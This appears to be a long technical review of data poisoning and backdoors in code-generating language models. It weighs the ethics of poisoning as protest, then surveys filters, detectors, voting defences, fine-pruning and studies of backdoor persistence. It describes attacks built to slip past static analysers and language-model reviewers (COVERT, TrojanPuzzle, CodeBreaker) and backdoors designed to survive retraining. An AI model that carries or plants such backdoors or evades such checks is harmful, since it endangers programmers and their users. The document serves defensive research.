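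There is no good evidence that Poison Fountain has harmed a model. Even if a crawler collected the code, the developer's filters might remove it. Random mistakes are also less efficient than a backdoor, because they don't all teach the model the same thing. In the ECB example, 241 files were enough because they all contained the same bad choice in the same context. If each file contained a different bug, clean examples would outnumber the one bad example in nearly every case.

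Supporters of poisoning sometimes overlook this difference. Stuff (2026), a South African technology site, republished an article in which three academics at Monash University in Australia say that 250 poisoned documents could compromise models of any size. The poisoned documents in the study behind that number all trained models to give the same response to one trigger, so the study didn't show that 250 files of assorted mistakes would make a model worse in general.

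Other projects mainly try to make crawling more expensive. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a free program that gives crawlers nonsense text instead of a site's real pages. Website owners have reason to use it because heavy crawling can overload a site. Even if no model trains on the nonsense, the crawler's owner still has to pay to collect and discard it.

### Is poisoning a legitimate protest?

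The Monash academics argue in Stuff that data poisoning can be a form of civil disobedience. They compare it with earlier sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls. They say poisoning may be ethical, even where it is illegal, if governments allow AI companies to violate people's rights to privacy, copyright or secure work. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought civil disobedience could help keep a constitutional system stable. They also mention CoProtector, a tool programmers can use to protect open-source repositories from exploitation by AI developers.

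The main objection is that poisoning harms the people who use the models. The Monash academics raise this themselves, noting that users tend to trust AI systems even when the answers are bad. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* adds that large companies clean their data, so poison may be more dangerous to the specialised models that hospitals and banks use, which often have narrower datasets and fewer checks. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems successfully, but finds it hard to see this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content online.

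The comparison with salt in the sugar bowl supports the objection more than the protest. A hotel guest tastes the salt at once and complains, which puts pressure on the employer. A programmer who gets subtly faulty code may not notice for months, and even then she will probably blame herself or an ordinary model error. Her customers, who may never have used an AI tool, could suffer too. Rawls also defined civil disobedience as a public act, but poisoned code works best if nobody can recognise it.

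The argument for protest is stronger when the protester affects only their own work and harms no strangers. A programmer who makes her own repository useless for training, and says so in its description, is mostly withdrawing something that belongs to her. Someone who secretly spreads insecure encryption code endangers people who have no say in how AI companies collect data, even if the motive is the same. Poison Fountain falls between these examples because it announces its purpose, but its supporters hide the faulty code from ordinary visitors.

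The law on data poisoning is unsettled. According to Stuff, the EU's AI Act requires developers to take measures against it, and people who poison data could face charges under American or British computer-misuse laws. They would probably also be breaking AI companies' terms of service.

### No confirmed case

No AI developer is publicly known to have confirmed that planted repositories harmed one of its training runs. None of the cases above includes such a confirmation, though one could have gone largely unnoticed in a technical report or security notice.

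A lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of an article from the technology site MakeUseOf, says that most large AI companies rarely comment on poisoning or ignore it altogether. OpenAI, however, has acknowledged that its crawlers encounter poisoning attempts. That doesn't show that the material passed the company's filters or that a model learned from it.

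A developer might also fail to notice a successful attack, since a backdoor may barely change a model's results on ordinary tests. To confirm an attack, the developer would have to find the planted files in its own corpus and show that they changed the model's behavior.

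## Filtering out poisoned files before training

Proving that planted files changed a finished model is hard, so developers do better to remove such files before training. The filters in this section evaluate what a file contains, which star counts and content hashes can't do. A filter's recall is the share of poisoned files it finds, and its false positive rate is the share of clean files it wrongly flags.

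### Duplicate removal and malware scans

Duplicate removal would have eliminated most of the poisoned files in some published experiments. Aghakhani and colleagues made 160 poisoned files from ten originals, with 16 copies of each. The Stack v2's rules would almost certainly group the copies of each original together, leaving at most ten of the 160 files.

A real attacker could avoid this by making the copies less alike or starting from more originals, as Aghakhani and colleagues point out. They used so many copies only to compare their attacks fairly.

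The next filter is a malware scan. Lozhkov and colleagues scanned The Stack v2 with ClamAV, a free virus scanner, using an extra collection of signatures from November 2023. They left out the signatures most likely to flag harmless files. The scan removed very few files. It covered source code, pull requests, issues and notebooks (documents that mix code with notes and results), but not documentation or Stack Overflow posts.

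A scan like this can find a known password stealer in a repository, but not a valid program that uses ECB. Scanning the documentation too wouldn't have caught the false technical texts in Hu and colleagues' experiment, because a virus scanner doesn't check whether a statement is true.

### Static analysis

Static analysis checks code for flaws without running it. It compares each file with a list of rules, such as one that flags every encryption call that selects ECB. This works well against an attacker who doesn't hide the bait. Aghakhani and colleagues repeated Schuster's attack using an insecure way of building web pages as the bait. An existing rule in the analysis tool Semgrep found every poisoned file.

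Analysing the whole corpus and dropping every file with a flaw would also remove many legitimate files, because honest programmers write a lot of insecure code. SSLv3, for example, was the default in some of Python's networking functions until 2016, and Schuster and colleagues note that it is still common in older programs.

How much code a developer would lose by filtering depends on the flaw. In 18,310 public repositories, Aghakhani and colleagues found 7 uses of their insecure web-page call, 87 of an unsafe way to load data, and 504 of a call that can let users reach files outside the intended folder. Dropping every file that contains one of these calls would remove very little code, and a developer worried about one particular flaw should probably do that. But most developers don't know which flaw an attacker has chosen, so they would have to filter for hundreds at once, and the losses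 would add up.

A rule also can't detect why a programmer made a choice. The outdated hash function MD5 is dangerous for storing passwords but fine for finding accidental duplicates in a photo album. Security tutorials and tests contain flaws on purpose, and a pull request that fixes a flaw includes the line it removes. A model trained without such examples might be worse at finding and repairing flaws.

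A compromise is to keep a flagged file but ignore the flagged lines when calculating the model's loss. Those lines would still be part of the model's context, but it wouldn't learn to write them. This should waste much less data than dropping whole files, although that is an inference from how training works, not a result from these experiments.

Static analysis doesn't help filter out poisoned files if the code the attacker wants the model to suggest has no security flaw. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a model to recommend its own software libraries instead of a rival's. The recommended code could be secure, so no security rule would flag it.

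### Attacks that pass static analysis

Researchers have built three attacks to get past these tools. Aghakhani and colleagues designed the first two, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle. COVERT puts the insecure code in comments and other descriptive text, which static analysers usually skip. A plain text search could still find it there, so TrojanPuzzle also leaves part of the insecure code out of the poisoned files. The model learns to fill in the missing part from the programmer's own code.

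The researchers fine-tuned CodeGen models on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 were poisoned. They tested four kinds of flaw and counted an attack as successful if at least one of the model's suggestions was insecure.

| Attack | 10 suggestions | 50 suggestions | 10 suggestions, twice as much training data | 10 suggestions, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code in plain view | 41.9% | 56.9% | 36.3% | 35.4% |
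| COVERT | 41.3% | 54.6% | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 38.5% | 20.0% | 18.5% |

The first three columns of results are for a model with 350 million parameters, and the last is for one with 2.7 billion. COVERT, which hides the code in comments, succeeded almost as often as the undisguised attack. TrojanPuzzle succeeded about half as often with ten suggestions. All these rates would be lower for a programmer who looked at only one suggestion.

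A developer can defeat both attacks by deleting all comments before training. But this would probably make the model less useful, because comments explain what code is for and coding assistants have to follow instructions in ordinary language. To catch COVERT, a developer would only need to search comments for the same insecure calls they look for in code.

Another weakness of both attacks is that the poisoned model writes the insecure code openly, so a static analyser that missed the training files can still catch the code in the programmer's editor. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeBreaker, an attack designed to remove this weakness. CodeBreaker uses GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code so that it does the same thing but no longer matches the analysers' rules. The model then learns to suggest the disguised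 version.

The researchers tested 50 disguised versions of each of 15 flaws on five analysers. All of them passed Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code wherever those tools had a relevant rule, but this was inevitable because the researchers had kept rewriting the code until it passed. CodeQL and SonarCloud were a fairer test because the researchers hadn't used them during the rewriting. The pass rate was between 94% and 100% for SonarCloud. It averaged 94% for CodeQL but fell to 62% for one flaw.

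CodeQL's results suggest that developers should use more than one analyser, preferably including private rules that attackers can't test against. But this offers limited protection, because an attacker who repeats one disguise in every file needs only one version that passes, and Yan's team used only versions that had passed all five tools.

The disguise didn't stop the model from learning the flaw. In one test, the trigger was a phrase in the programmer's file. Between 95 and 185 of the poisoned model's 400 suggestions contained the disguised flaw when the phrase was present, depending on the type of disguise and the length of training, and no more than two did when it was absent. The attack was less precise when the trigger was ordinary code, and the flaw appeared in up to 80 of 400 suggestions that should have been clean.

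Programmers didn't catch the disguised code either. Yan and colleagues asked ten programmers, six of whom had security experience, to complete a task with the poisoned model. Nine accepted at least one of its two disguised flaws, and the tenth edited the code slightly but left a flaw in place.

### Review by a language model

A language model can review code without a fixed list of rules, so it might recognise a flaw in an unfamiliar form. Yan and colleagues also tested this, after disguising the code further. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each reviewed one example of each of the 15 flaws ten times. GPT-3.5 missed the flaw in 146 of the 150 reviews and GPT-4 in 129.

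The researchers then disguised 30 flaws to get past GPT-4 and showed them to two models they hadn't used in the rewriting. Llama-3 caught one, and Gemini Advanced caught five. Gemini's better result suggests that a different reviewer can help, but Gemini still missed most of the flaws.

GPT-4 also raised many false alarms. In three of the 30 disguised flaws, it flagged one of two common programming operations that the disguise relied on. To test whether it was detecting the actual danger, Yan and colleagues gave it 20 harmless pieces of code containing each operation. It flagged all 20 with the first operation and 13 with the second. Its few successes may therefore have come from a general tendency to flag these operations. Any filter based on those judgments would remove a lot of harmless code.

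These models date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones are probably much better at finding disguised flaws, but also better at writing them. As with quality scores, a private reviewer would be harder to fool than a public one that the attacker can test against.

The cost of such a review is manageable. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as reading, so a reviewer the size of StarCoder2-15B could read The Stack v2's 775 billion tokens of code for about

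$$\frac{775\text{ billion}}{3\times 4{,}100\text{ billion}}\approx 6\%$$

of the computation that StarCoder2-15B's training on 4.1 trillion tokens took. A reviewer ten times larger would need about 63%. Developers who already score files with a language model, as Seed-Coder's did, could ask it about security at the same time.

*GUARD* (2025) describes a reviewer for a narrower kind of training data, in which each sample contains a programming problem and the reasoning steps meant to solve it. One part checks whether the steps solve the problem and looks for suspicious patterns. Another uses retrieved examples to rewrite the steps in suspicious samples, so the developer doesn't have to discard those samples. Checking for correctness this way would be harder with files from GitHub, because an ordinary file doesn't come with a problem statement.

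### Detectors that look inside the model

Some detectors look for signs of poisoning in the model rather than in the code. When a model processes a file, it converts the text into lists of numbers, called representations, which it uses to predict the next token. If the model has learned a backdoor, its representations of poisoned files may differ from those of clean ones. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, uses it to find the poisoned files, removes them and trains again.

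**Activation clustering** sorts the representations into two groups and treats one as poisoned. Schuster and colleagues reduced each representation to ten numbers, then used k-means, a standard method that puts similar items together. Activation clustering works if poisoning is the biggest difference between files. Otherwise, the two groups will reflect whatever difference is biggest, such as whether a file handles web pages or mathematics.

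**The spectral signature** gives each file a score. Let $h_i$ be the representation of file $i$, $\bar h$ the average over all files, and $v$ the direction in which the representations vary most, as a vector of length 1. The score is

$$s_i=\bigl((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\bigr)^2.$$

A file that lies 3 units from the average along $v$, on either side, scores 9. A file that differs from the average only at right angles to $v$ scores 0, however unusual it is. The developer removes every file that scores above a threshold. This works if the poisoned files are far from the average along $v$, but a poisoned file that is mostly an ordinary program may be close to it.

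Schuster and colleagues tested both detectors on their own attacks. Both detectors need examples of poisoned files, and the researchers supplied some of the attacker's. This gave the defender a big advantage, since a real developer wouldn't have those files.

| Model and attack | Activation clustering: false positives | Activation clustering: recall | Spectral signature: false positives | Spectral signature: recall |
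|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 45.0% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 43.0% |
| GPT-2, ECB, targeted | 41.2% | 92.3% | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3, targeted | 42.9% | 73.0% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| Pythia, ECB | 87.5% | 100.0% | 54.8% | 39.0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 33.6% | 100.0% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Pythia, ECB, targeted | 54.9% | 100.0% | 50.1% | 42.3% |
| Pythia, SSLv3, targeted | 44.5% | 99.7% | 17.8% | 100.0% |

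Deleting half of all files at random would give a false positive rate of 50% and a recall of 50%. The spectral signature did no better than random deletion in six of the eight tests, because it flagged clean files at least as often as poisoned ones. It did much better on the SSLv3 attacks against Pythia. Activation clustering beat random deletion in every test, though only slightly for ECB on GPT-2.

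Other researchers disagree about how well these detectors work on code. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, found that both detectors missed most poisoned samples in tasks such as finding defects, but *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes activation clustering as effective at finding samples with inserted triggers. The results probably depend heavily on the attack, the model and the settings, which is a problem for a developer who doesn't know what the attack looks like.

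### Why false positives matter so much

Suppose a corpus has a million files, of which 800 are poisoned. A detector with 75% recall and a 45% false positive rate, like activation clustering in the second row of the table, would find 600 of the poisoned files and miss 200. It would also flag about 450,000 of the 999,200 clean files.

The share of flagged files that are really poisoned is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,N_p}{r\,N_p+f\,N_c}=\frac{0.75\times 800}{0.75\times 800+0.45\times 999{,}200}\approx 0.13\%,$$

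where $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false positive rate, and $N_p$ and $N_c$ the numbers of poisoned and clean files. Someone who checked the flagged files by hand would find one poisoned file in about 750. For half of the flagged files to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.06%.

Deleting everything the detector flags, without a manual check, would remove nearly half of the clean data and might not stop the attack. In the earlier example, 800 poisoned files raised the probability of ECB to 75%. If the detector removed clean calls at the same 45% rate as other clean code, about 149 of the 270 CBC calls and 17 of the 30 clean ECB calls would remain, along with 200 poisoned ones. ECB would still have a probability of about 59% and be the model's first suggestion.

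False positives are less serious when their rate is moderate and recall is very high. Deleting 8% of the clean files to remove all the poisoned ones would be worthwhile for most developers. By comparison, SantaCoder's star filter removed about two thirds of the data.

### Detectors for poisoned code

Li and colleagues designed a detector called CodeDetector that searches for the trigger itself. It first trains a model on the suspect dataset and uses a method called integrated gradients to estimate how much each word influences the model's answers. It then inserts each influential word into a set of test programs. If $p$ is the model's accuracy before the insertion and $p_w$ its accuracy with the word $w$ added, CodeDetector treats $w$ as a trigger when

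$$\frac{p-p_w}{p}\ge t.$$

If the threshold $t$ is 0.3, a word that reduces accuracy from 60% to 40% counts as a trigger, because accuracy has fallen by a third. CodeDetector then removes every sample that contains the word.

Li and colleagues tested it on datasets in which 2% of the samples were poisoned.

| Type of trigger | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One meaningless word | 99.5% | 100% |
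| A renamed function or variable | 89.4% | 100% |
| A number written as a calculation | 86.6% | 100% |
| A line of code with no effect | 73.5% | 100% |
| Different code for each sample, written by a language model | 37.7% | 40.8% |

Precision would be lower on a real corpus. The figures in the fourth row imply that CodeDetector wrongly removed about 0.7% of the clean samples. At the same rate, it would remove about 7,400 clean files from the million-file corpus to find the 800 poisoned ones, for a precision of roughly 10%. Losing that much clean code would still do little harm. The last row is more worrying because an attacker who varies the trigger can keep most of the poisoned samples in the dataset.

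Sun and colleagues built their own version of CodeDetector and got poor results. One of their triggers was a whole line of code, and inserting any single word from it lowered the model's score by at most 0.01, far too little to reach the threshold. They asked the original researchers for help but had received no reply when they published, so the poor results could come from how they rebuilt CodeDetector.

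Their own detector, KillBadCode, relies on the fact that programmers repeat each other a great deal, so a trigger that someone has inserted into a program tends to look out of place. It uses a very simple language model that predicts each token from the three before it, and learns from a small set of clean code. The detector deletes one token at a time from each suspect sample and checks whether the rest becomes easier to predict. For each token, it adds up these improvements across the dataset:

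$$\Delta(w)=\sum_{s}\max\bigl(0,\;e(s)-e(s\setminus w)\bigr),$$

where $e(s)$ measures how hard sample $s$ is to predict and $s\setminus w$ is the same sample without the token $w$. If a sample contains the token several times, each deletion counts separately. KillBadCode treats the tokens with the highest totals as triggers and removes every sample that contains one.

Adding up the improvements across samples is important because many ordinary tokens look odd in a single program. A trigger looks odd in every sample where it appears, so its total stands out. ONION, an older detector, judges each sample separately, and it flagged a large share of clean code in Sun's tests.

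Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode on five kinds of poisoning in each of four tasks: finding defects, recognising copied code, searching for code and repairing code. The filter found all the poisoned samples, with an average false positive rate of 8.3%. In the defect task, one attack succeeded 99.2% of the time without the filter and 33.5% with it. A model trained only on clean data gave the attacker's answer 30.8% of the time, so the filter removed nearly all the attack's effect.

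The detector did worse when it used larger language models. In one comparison, it had a false positive rate of 3.8% and took 20 minutes with the simple model, compared with 92.9% and more than 21 hours with CodeLlama. Sun and colleagues think the larger models use so much context that one strange token hardly affects their predictions.

These results don't show that KillBadCode would stop the attacks on code completion described earlier, because Sun's team didn't test that task. In Schuster's attack, the trigger is an ordinary encryption call and the bait is an option that real programs use, so neither looks out of place. The detector might do better against CodeBreaker, because disguised code is likely to look unusual, but the team didn't test that either.

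A small number of poisoned files could also escape detection in a large corpus. Sun and colleagues poisoned 1% of the samples, more than ten times the share in the million-file example. Suppose deleting the trigger improves the prediction by 0.05 in each of 800 poisoned files, for a total of 40. If deleting an ordinary token improves it by only 0.001 in each of 100,000 files, the total is 100, and that token would rank higher than the trigger. This problem would arise with any method that adds up evidence over the whole corpus.

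Some experimental evidence supports this concern. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) examines attacks on the software that finds code examples for a model to read. The researchers tried several defences, including activation clustering and a token detector much like KillBadCode. None of the attacks was effectively detectable when the data contained only ten poisoned samples.

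Another approach is to train a detector on examples of known attacks. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) describes one such detector, CodeGarrison, which classifies samples by their representations. To see whether it could detect a new attack, the researchers left one poisoning technique out of its training data and then tested it on samples made with that technique. This is a sensible test because an attacker who knows about the detector will avoid the techniques it was trained on.

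*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) notes that researchers have studied defences for code models much less than defences for images or ordinary text. Many of the tests on code use small models that classify or repair short pieces of code. A developer who used these defences to clean a corpus like The Stack v2 would be applying them to a much larger and more varied collection than they were built for.

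### Suspicious repositories and known attacks

A developer could also look for repositories that are unusual as a whole. The poisoned files in each of Schuster's attacks contained about 180,000 lines of code on average. If the attacker put them all in one repository, it would be among the largest 1.5% in the training corpus. But removing every repository of more than 180,000 lines would discard about 42% of the code in that corpus. The attacker could also easily avoid this filter by dividing the files among several repositories or making them shorter.

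Targeted attacks leave a more useful clue, because the poisoned files contain the feature that identifies the victim. Comparing whole files isn't enough to find the poisoned ones, though. Schuster and colleagues used a program that detects copied code to compare the target projects with the attacker's files and with random files. It matched an average of 42 lines in the attacker's files and 46 in the random files, so the attacker's files looked slightly less suspicious.

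Searching for the identifying feature itself should work much better. A company could search a public corpus for its copyright notice and check every repository that contains the notice but doesn't belong to the company. Schuster and colleagues expect this to be effective, but point out that a dataset's maintainer can't do it for every company and programmer who might be a target. The search would also turn up many legitimate copies, since open-source licences usually require people who reuse code to keep its copyright notice.

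Poisoned files are easiest to find once somebody has identified the attack, because a developer who knows the bait or the trigger can find most of them with a simple text search. TrojanPuzzle would require searching for the parts that its files don't hide. Developers who discover a poisoned repository should therefore publish the details so that others can search their own corpora before the next training run.

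## Limiting the damage during and after training

No filter catches every poisoned file, so developers also need to limit the damage from those that get through. They can reduce each file's influence during training, repair the finished model, search it for a backdoor, or check the code it writes.

### Voting among separate models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a training method with a mathematical guarantee against a limited number of poisoned files. The developer splits the training data so that each file belongs to only one part, trains a separate model on each part, and uses the answer that gets the most votes. Adding a poisoned file can therefore change at most one vote.

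Suppose 100 models choose a mode for AES encryption, and 70 vote for CBC and 30 for ECB. In the worst case, each poisoned file turns a CBC vote into an ECB vote. After $r$ such files, CBC has $70-r$ votes and ECB has $30+r$, so CBC still wins if

$$70-r>30+r,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r<20.$$

Nineteen added files can't change the answer, and a twentieth can at most produce a tie. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the answer is safe against

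$$r\le\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-\tau}{2}\right\rfloor$$

added files, where $\tau$ is 1 if ties go against the winner and 0 otherwise. With 70 votes to 30, that is 19 or 20 files.

The guarantee is weaker against edits to existing files. Levine and Feizi assign each file to a part by a hash of its contents, so an edited file usually moves to another part and can change two votes. The same 70–30 vote is therefore safe against only 10 edited files, or 9 if ties go to ECB.

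A developer sees only the data as collected, including any poison, but the guarantee also covers removing files from that data. If the vote is 70–30 for CBC, removing any 19 files wouldn't change the result. So if attackers planted no more than 19 files, clean data would have given the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

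The guarantee requires training to be exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples and fix the random seed. The guarantee is also stated in terms of changes to the final training data, not uploads. For example, if duplicate removal keeps an attacker's near-copy and drops the original from another part, one upload changes two parts.

In image classification tests, the guarantee covered at least half of the test images against more than 500 images added to the training data for handwritten digits, but against only nine for small colour photographs. Harder tasks probably need more data per model, which leaves fewer models to vote, and writing code is much harder than classifying either kind of image.

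*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the same idea by using each sample in several models to obtain stronger guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is right, this kind of voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Any large improvement would then have to come from models that learn more from less data.

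### Grouping files by owner

A guarantee against 20 poisoned files does little when an attacker can upload hundreds. In the earlier example, a corpus had 270 CBC calls and 30 ECB calls, and 241 poisoned files made ECB the top suggestion. If a content hash spread all these files over 100 parts, each part would average 2.7 clean CBC calls and about 2.7 ECB calls, most of them poisoned. The vote would be close to a tie, so splitting the data would have made the attack only slightly harder.

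Assigning files to parts by repository owner works much better against this attack. If one account published all 241 files, they would all be in the same part and could change only one vote. A 70–30 vote would be safe against 19 dishonest owners, however many files each published.

The attacker can respond by opening more accounts. If he knows how the developer assigns owners to parts, he needs 21 accounts, each in a different suitable part, to be sure of winning. If the assignment is secret and random, some accounts will share a part and others will land in parts whose models already vote for ECB. He would then need about 36 accounts on average, even if each one reliably changes its model's vote, but that many are still easy to open. Grouping by owner also fails if he gets poisoned code into other people's projects through pull requests.

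The burden on the developer is much higher. The Stack v2 has about 775 billion tokens of code, so each of 100 parts would have 7.75 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 390 million parameters, compared with 15 billion for the largest StarCoder2 model. The developer could instead train 100 large models on repeated passes over their small parts, but giving each one as much training as StarCoder2-15B would take 100 times as much compute. Either way, all 100 models would have to run for every suggestion.

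### Guarantees for generated text

Voting is also harder to apply to text than to images. Changing one word of an answer can change everything after it, and two answers can differ in wording while meaning the same thing. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) deals with this by defining two kinds of guarantee. Stability means that a given number of changes to the training data can't alter the output. Validity means that they can't produce a particular harmful output.

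Suppose 60 of 100 models vote for CBC, 30 for GCM (another safe mode) and 10 for ECB. An attacker who wants any result other than CBC needs to change 16 votes, which would make GCM win by 46 to 44. To make ECB win, the attacker needs to change 26 votes, which would put ECB ahead of CBC by 36 to 34. A developer who worries only about ECB therefore gets a stronger guarantee from the same models.

For longer outputs, the models vote on one token at a time, and the guarantee for the whole passage is the lowest guarantee among its tokens. If three tokens are safe against 20, 15 and 9 changes, the passage is safe against 9.

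Ghitu and Wicker tested the method on an agent that has to choose the right tool for a request. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For a typical request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent choose another tool. The combined models chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model without fine-tuning. But on one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but would require much more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but it lowered accuracy to 54% and the minimum number of poisoned examples for a typical request to 163.

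The guarantees covered much shorter stretches of text in ordinary conversation. With 20 parts and a single poisoned example, the best method could guarantee only that about the first eight tokens of an answer would not change.

Voting was more effective in practice than these guarantees suggest. In one test, the researchers poisoned 10% of a dataset of preferred and rejected answers, far more than any guarantee covered. The highest attack success rate against a single model was 48.9%, and voting among 20 models reduced it to 5.7%.

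This method protects only the data used after pretraining. All 500 models in the tool experiment began as copies of the same pretrained model, so they could all share a backdoor learned from scraped code and vote the same way. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) examines the models' internals to measure robustness, but only against attackers who change labels, and ordinary code files don't have separate labels.

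### Caps on each source

Developers can get some of the benefit of grouping by owner with far fewer resources by limiting how much data each owner can contribute to a single model. With a cap of ten files per owner, the attacker in the ECB example would need 25 accounts for his 241 files. The cap should apply to owners rather than repositories because, as Schuster and colleagues point out, an attacker can divide his files among several repositories.

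A general cap would discard some useful code from large projects, but less than excluding those projects would. A narrower cap could apply only to security choices, with the developer keeping, for example, at most one file per owner that sets an AES mode. If the 300 clean calls came from 300 different owners, the attacker would need 241 accounts. If the developer also required each repository to have at least 50 stars, the stars would cost the attacker $1,446 at the lowest advertised price, compared with $6 for a single repository containing all the files.

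The cap would help less if a few owners had written most of the clean calls. If the 300 calls came from 100 owners in the same proportions, 90 CBC calls and 10 ECB calls would remain, and an attacker would need only 81 accounts to make ECB calls outnumber CBC calls. These figures are calculated, not experimental, and assume that the developer can't tell that the accounts belong to one person. The game-cheat campaign described earlier used 1,557 accounts, so caps would hinder such a group but wouldn't stop it.

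### Fine-pruning

A developer who suspects that a finished model is poisoned can try to repair it. Fine-pruning removes the parts of the model that are mostly inactive on clean data, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. The developer then trains the model a little further on clean data to recover accuracy lost to the pruning.

Schuster and colleagues removed the least active 80% of the units in the last layer of their poisoned models, then fine-tuned on clean files they had set aside. The table covers their successful data-poisoning attacks with ECB and SSLv3.

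| Model and bait | First suggestion, poisoned model | First suggestion, repaired model | In top five, clean model | In top five, repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 93.6% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 90.5% | 0.1% | 91.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-2, ECB, targeted | 49.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 89.9% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3, targeted | 46.3% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 30.2% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 39.5% | 7.3% | 4.2% | 69.9% |
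| Pythia, SSLv3, targeted | 96.7% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 70.6% |

The repair worked well for GPT-2. The insecure options often stayed among its top five suggestions, but they had been there before the attack too. In Pythia, SSLv3 was rarely in the top five before the attack but remained there about 70% of the time after the repair.

Fine-pruning also made the models less accurate at ordinary completion, by up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and about 7 for Pythia (the paper's text says 6.9). The poisoning had barely reduced their accuracy. A developer who isn't sure that a model is poisoned would therefore have to accept lower accuracy to remove a backdoor that might not exist. Fine-pruning also needs a trustworthy set of clean code, which is hard to get if the developer's only source is the same public repositories.

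### Do backdoors survive later training?

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to make it follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. If this also removed backdoors, they would not need a separate repair.

Research from 2024 gave reason to doubt that later training would remove a backdoor. In the best-known study, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that responded to phrases such as "Current year: 2024". Tran and colleagues report that these backdoors persisted through instruction training and adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues showing that poisoning can also survive later training.

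Hu and colleagues also measured how well their backdoors survived each stage of clean training: training on examples of good behaviour, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The table shows how often their largest model gave the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger | After examples | After answer pairs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
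| Company name in a file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string of characters | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The second and third stages made almost no difference, probably because nothing in the clean data contradicted what the model had learned about the trigger.

Further training on clean data can work better, as it did in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Whether a backdoor survives seems to depend on what it does, how the model learned it, and how closely the clean data resembles the trigger.

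An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive further training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* describes a method called P-Trojan, which chooses trigger words so that training the model on its normal task also strengthens the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests P-Trojan by fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data from the original task, then on programming and mathematics. A related method, PersistBD, adjusts a model that already has a backdoor. This requires access to the model's weights, so an attacker who can only publish repositories cannot use it.

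### Poison with Style

*Poison with Style*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is some of the strongest evidence that a backdoor can resist repair. Tran and colleagues used the layout that the Yapf formatter gives Python code as the trigger. On test programs generated by a language model, their poisoned 32-billion-parameter model failed to check input properly 94.9% of the time when the code was in Yapf's style, compared with 3.2% when it was unformatted.

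Asking the model for secure code made almost no difference, and changing Yapf's settings helped only a little. With a smaller model, the attack's success rate on the same flaw fell from about 97% to about 91% after one settings change, and somewhat further after more. When the researchers also trained that model on altered layouts, the rate stayed above 98%. A defence called SVEN, which adds a learned prefix to each request, reduced the rate to about 20%, but mainly because the share of code that compiled fell from 99% to 53%.

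The researchers also tried to repair the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, either by fine-tuning it on 8,000 secure programs or by using BEEAR, a form of adversarial training. BEEAR was too computationally demanding for them to run on the larger model.

| Flaw triggered by Yapf style | No repair | Fine-tuning | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to check input | 97.6% | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| Letting users reach files outside the intended folder | 85.8% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
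| Letting users run commands on the server | 90.7% | 82.3% | 87.8% |
| Letting users put scripts into a web page | 85.8% | 84.6% | 80.7% |
| Letting users alter a database query | 72.4% | 60.2% | 57.8% |

According to the paper's text, success stayed above 80% for every flaw after BEEAR, but the paper's figure for database queries is 57.8%. Even so, neither method came close to removing any of the backdoors.

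These results are about model poisoning and provide little evidence about scraped data. For each flaw, Tran and colleagues used between 13,638 and 32,706 training samples, about half of them poisoned. Unlike someone who uploads files to GitHub, they also controlled the order of training.

Two of the researchers' preliminary tests suggest that scraped data would make the attack harder. They first trained the smaller model on the poisoned samples mixed with about 100,000 ordinary programs. The resulting model behaved almost exactly like the original, so they then trained on the ordinary programs first and the poisoned samples afterwards.

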